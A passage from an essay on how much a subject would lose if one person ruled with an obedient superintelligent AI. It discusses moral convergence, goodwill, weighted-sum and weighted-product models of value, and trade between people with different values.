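He does not think we should therefore regard everyone else as a threat. If any difference in values were fatal, people could not trust even themselves after reading a book or falling in love, and he takes this as a sign that the argument has gone too far. He believes a great many humans would do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future. They would not kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live.

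Most people in the survey by Krys and his colleagues did not consider maximum happiness ideal. A ruler who shared their view would have little reason to turn whole galaxies into a single perfect experience. But someone driven enough to take over the world might be less moderate.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic about convergence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that people now agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. If everyone had plenty of all three, people would have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure might then want to live in constant bliss, which might seem hardly a life at all to someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants.

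Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Without such pressure, a ruler's views might develop in any direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. People whose views are close now may end up far apart after much more reflection.

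A very capable AI adviser could settle some disputes by correcting mistakes of fact and logic, but not all of them if people began with different intuitions or different ideas of what counts as a good argument. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences were best, including many that no human has ever had. There are so many possible experiences that shared human preferences would be extremely unlikely to lead them to the same answer.

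The argument depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, reflection might lead everyone to them, including aliens and AIs, although people might dislike what they found and ignore it. If there are none, little would lead different people to the same moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with anyone else.

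A ruler might also refuse to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would think they should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a ruler would create the best possible future, but that is a very high standard. A companion essay, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, calls a future "mostly great" only if it is at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could realistically reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a happy civilization that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of that best future, yet most people would be delighted to live there. A subject who wants a family,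 good friends and freedom to worship needs much less agreement from the ruler than the best future would require.

### Whether ordinary goodwill is enough

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated what would happen if one person controlled a superintelligent AI that obeyed orders. Both would prefer that nobody had such power, but they disagreed about how badly that person would use it.

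Herd argued that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that even a little goodwill would be enough when generosity cost almost nothing. He attributed most suffering under past rulers to greed, fear and incompetence rather than to cruelty for its own sake. Russian nobles, for example, exploited their serfs mainly because freeing them would have made the nobles poorer. In his view, a ruler with unlimited wealth, no rivals and an honest adviser would be free of all three. Herd put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, but stressed that his guesses were unreliable.

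But cousin_it disagreed, arguing that subjects have usually been worse off under rulers with more absolute power. He cited King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Herd replied that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligent AI would not need. But being useless to the ruler is not much protection because, as cousin_it pointed out, such a ruler could create new creatures and prefer them to us. He also doubted that people are as generous as Herd believes, since rich societies still have a lot of homelessness they could easily prevent.

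Herd and cousin_it also disagreed about how reflection would change a ruler. Herd expects that after decades or centuries of secure rule, most people would end up caring about everyone's welfare and freedom while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He thinks this follows logically from motives that most humans have. According to cousin_it, a ruler would want an AI that never contradicted him, and he would come to see other people as less important or less real. Another participant objected that an AI adviser could just as easily lead the ruler to Confucianism or Christianity.

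Herd is right that abundance would remove many of the usual reasons for cruelty. But a ruler can mean well without knowing what other people want. One of cousin_it's examples is a well-meaning ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy. Greater wealth would only make that programme easier to run.

Nobody has watched a person reflect for centuries, so the evidence on convergence is indirect, but it gives Herd little support. Most people in the 60-country survey about dividing $1,000 seemed to think it right to favour those close to them, so they might still do so after reflection. Mozi and Mencius both thought hard about whether people should favour those close to them and reached opposite conclusions.

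### A ruler and a subject who value the same three goods

How much a subject would lose also depends on how goods combine to make a life or a society valuable. Suppose a ruler and a subject both care only about comfort, friendship and worship. The ruler weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the subject weights them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ruler decides what share of all resources to spend on each.

Value might be a *weighted sum*, in which each good's share is multiplied by its weight and the results are added together. The ruler then does best by spending everything on comfort, because each unit spent there adds 0.5, more than for any other good. That gives the subject a value of 0.2. If the subject had been in charge, they would have spent everything on worship and got 0.5, so they get 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40% of the best possible.

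Value might instead be a *weighted product*, in which each share is raised to the power of its weight and the results are multiplied. A society with no friendship then has no value, however comfortable it is, so the ruler has to fund all three goods. The ruler does best by setting the shares equal to the ruler's own weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. For the subject, this is worth 0.5^0.2 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.2^0.5, or about 0.27. The subject's own choice of 20%, 30% and 50% would be worth about 0.36, so the subject gets about 76% of the best possible value.

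The table shows how these figures change if the ruler and the subject have less in common.

| What the ruler does | Subject's share of the best possible, weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| Values all three goods | 40% | 76% |
| Does not value worship at all | 40% | 0% |
| Funds a form of worship that is half as good to the subject | 40% | 54% |
| Funds a form of worship that is worthless to the subject | 40% | 0% |
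| Funds every good in a form that is half as good to the subject | 20% | 38% |
| Provides nothing for the subject | 0% | 0% |

If the value of an outcome is the sum of the goods in it, how well the subject does depends mostly on whether the ruler has the same first priority. If it is the product, the subject still does fairly well under a ruler who ranks the goods in the opposite order, as long as the ruler leaves none of them out. The size of the shared core therefore matters more when value is a product, and shared priority matters less.

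Real lives seem to lie somewhere in between. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain, which can spoil most of the rest. In that case, the value of the life is closer to a product of its parts. But few people think that a life without worship, or without children, is worthless.

The same essay shows how low a product can be when nobody makes sure that every good is present. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A ruler who cared about all five would not leave them to chance. The danger is that the ruler has never thought of one of them or does not believe it is good.

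The third and fourth rows concern how a good is realized. A ruler who builds cathedrals has funded worship, but not in a form that suits a devout Muslim. The simplest remedy would be to hand out resources and let people choose the form themselves, but that requires a ruler who values other people's freedom as well as worship.

In the last row, the subject is outside the ruler's scope of concern, so it makes no difference how similar their values are. Ordinary favouritism would do much less damage. If a ruler gave each of 1,000 friends and relatives 1.7 times as much as anyone else, the average answer in the 60-country survey, the other eight billion people would still receive almost exactly what they would under an equal split. But a few participants gave strangers nothing, and a ruler like them might do the same. A cruel ruler could go further and make people's lives worse than having no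 life at all.

### What happens when the ruler has more than enough

Great wealth could change which formula fits the ruler's behaviour. People's wants for food, comfort and company are fairly easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rich people to satisfy such wants and then spend nearly everything else on whatever they never get enough of. A ruler might therefore fund many goods at first, as the weighted product implies, and then spend the rest on one, as the weighted sum implies.

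That last want might be to help others, as Herd hopes, but it could be to own more galaxies or build shrines to oneself. Today's billionaires are weak evidence for Herd's hope. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. But a tiny share of a ruler's resources might satisfy everything that most subjects want for themselves. People whose own wants have no limit would lose most, along with people who care what the ruler does with the rest.

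### Trade in place of agreement

People with different values do not have to converge if they can bargain. One group might want a pleasant human society in our own galaxy, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, leaving both with nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes one project can serve two sets of values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who had both.

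People whose values are very similar may have less to gain from trading. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods may want the same resources for incompatible purposes, while either could more easily bargain with someone who cares mostly about nature. Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who loves them. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of what trade had gained.

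In the example of the three goods, suppose the ruler and the subject had equal power and split the difference between their preferred budgets. Each would get 70% of the best possible if value is a sum, and about 94% if it is a product. When the ruler decides alone, the subject gets only 40% and 76% respectively. But the ruler already gets 100%, and a subject who owns nothing can't offer the ruler anything in exchange for giving up part of that.
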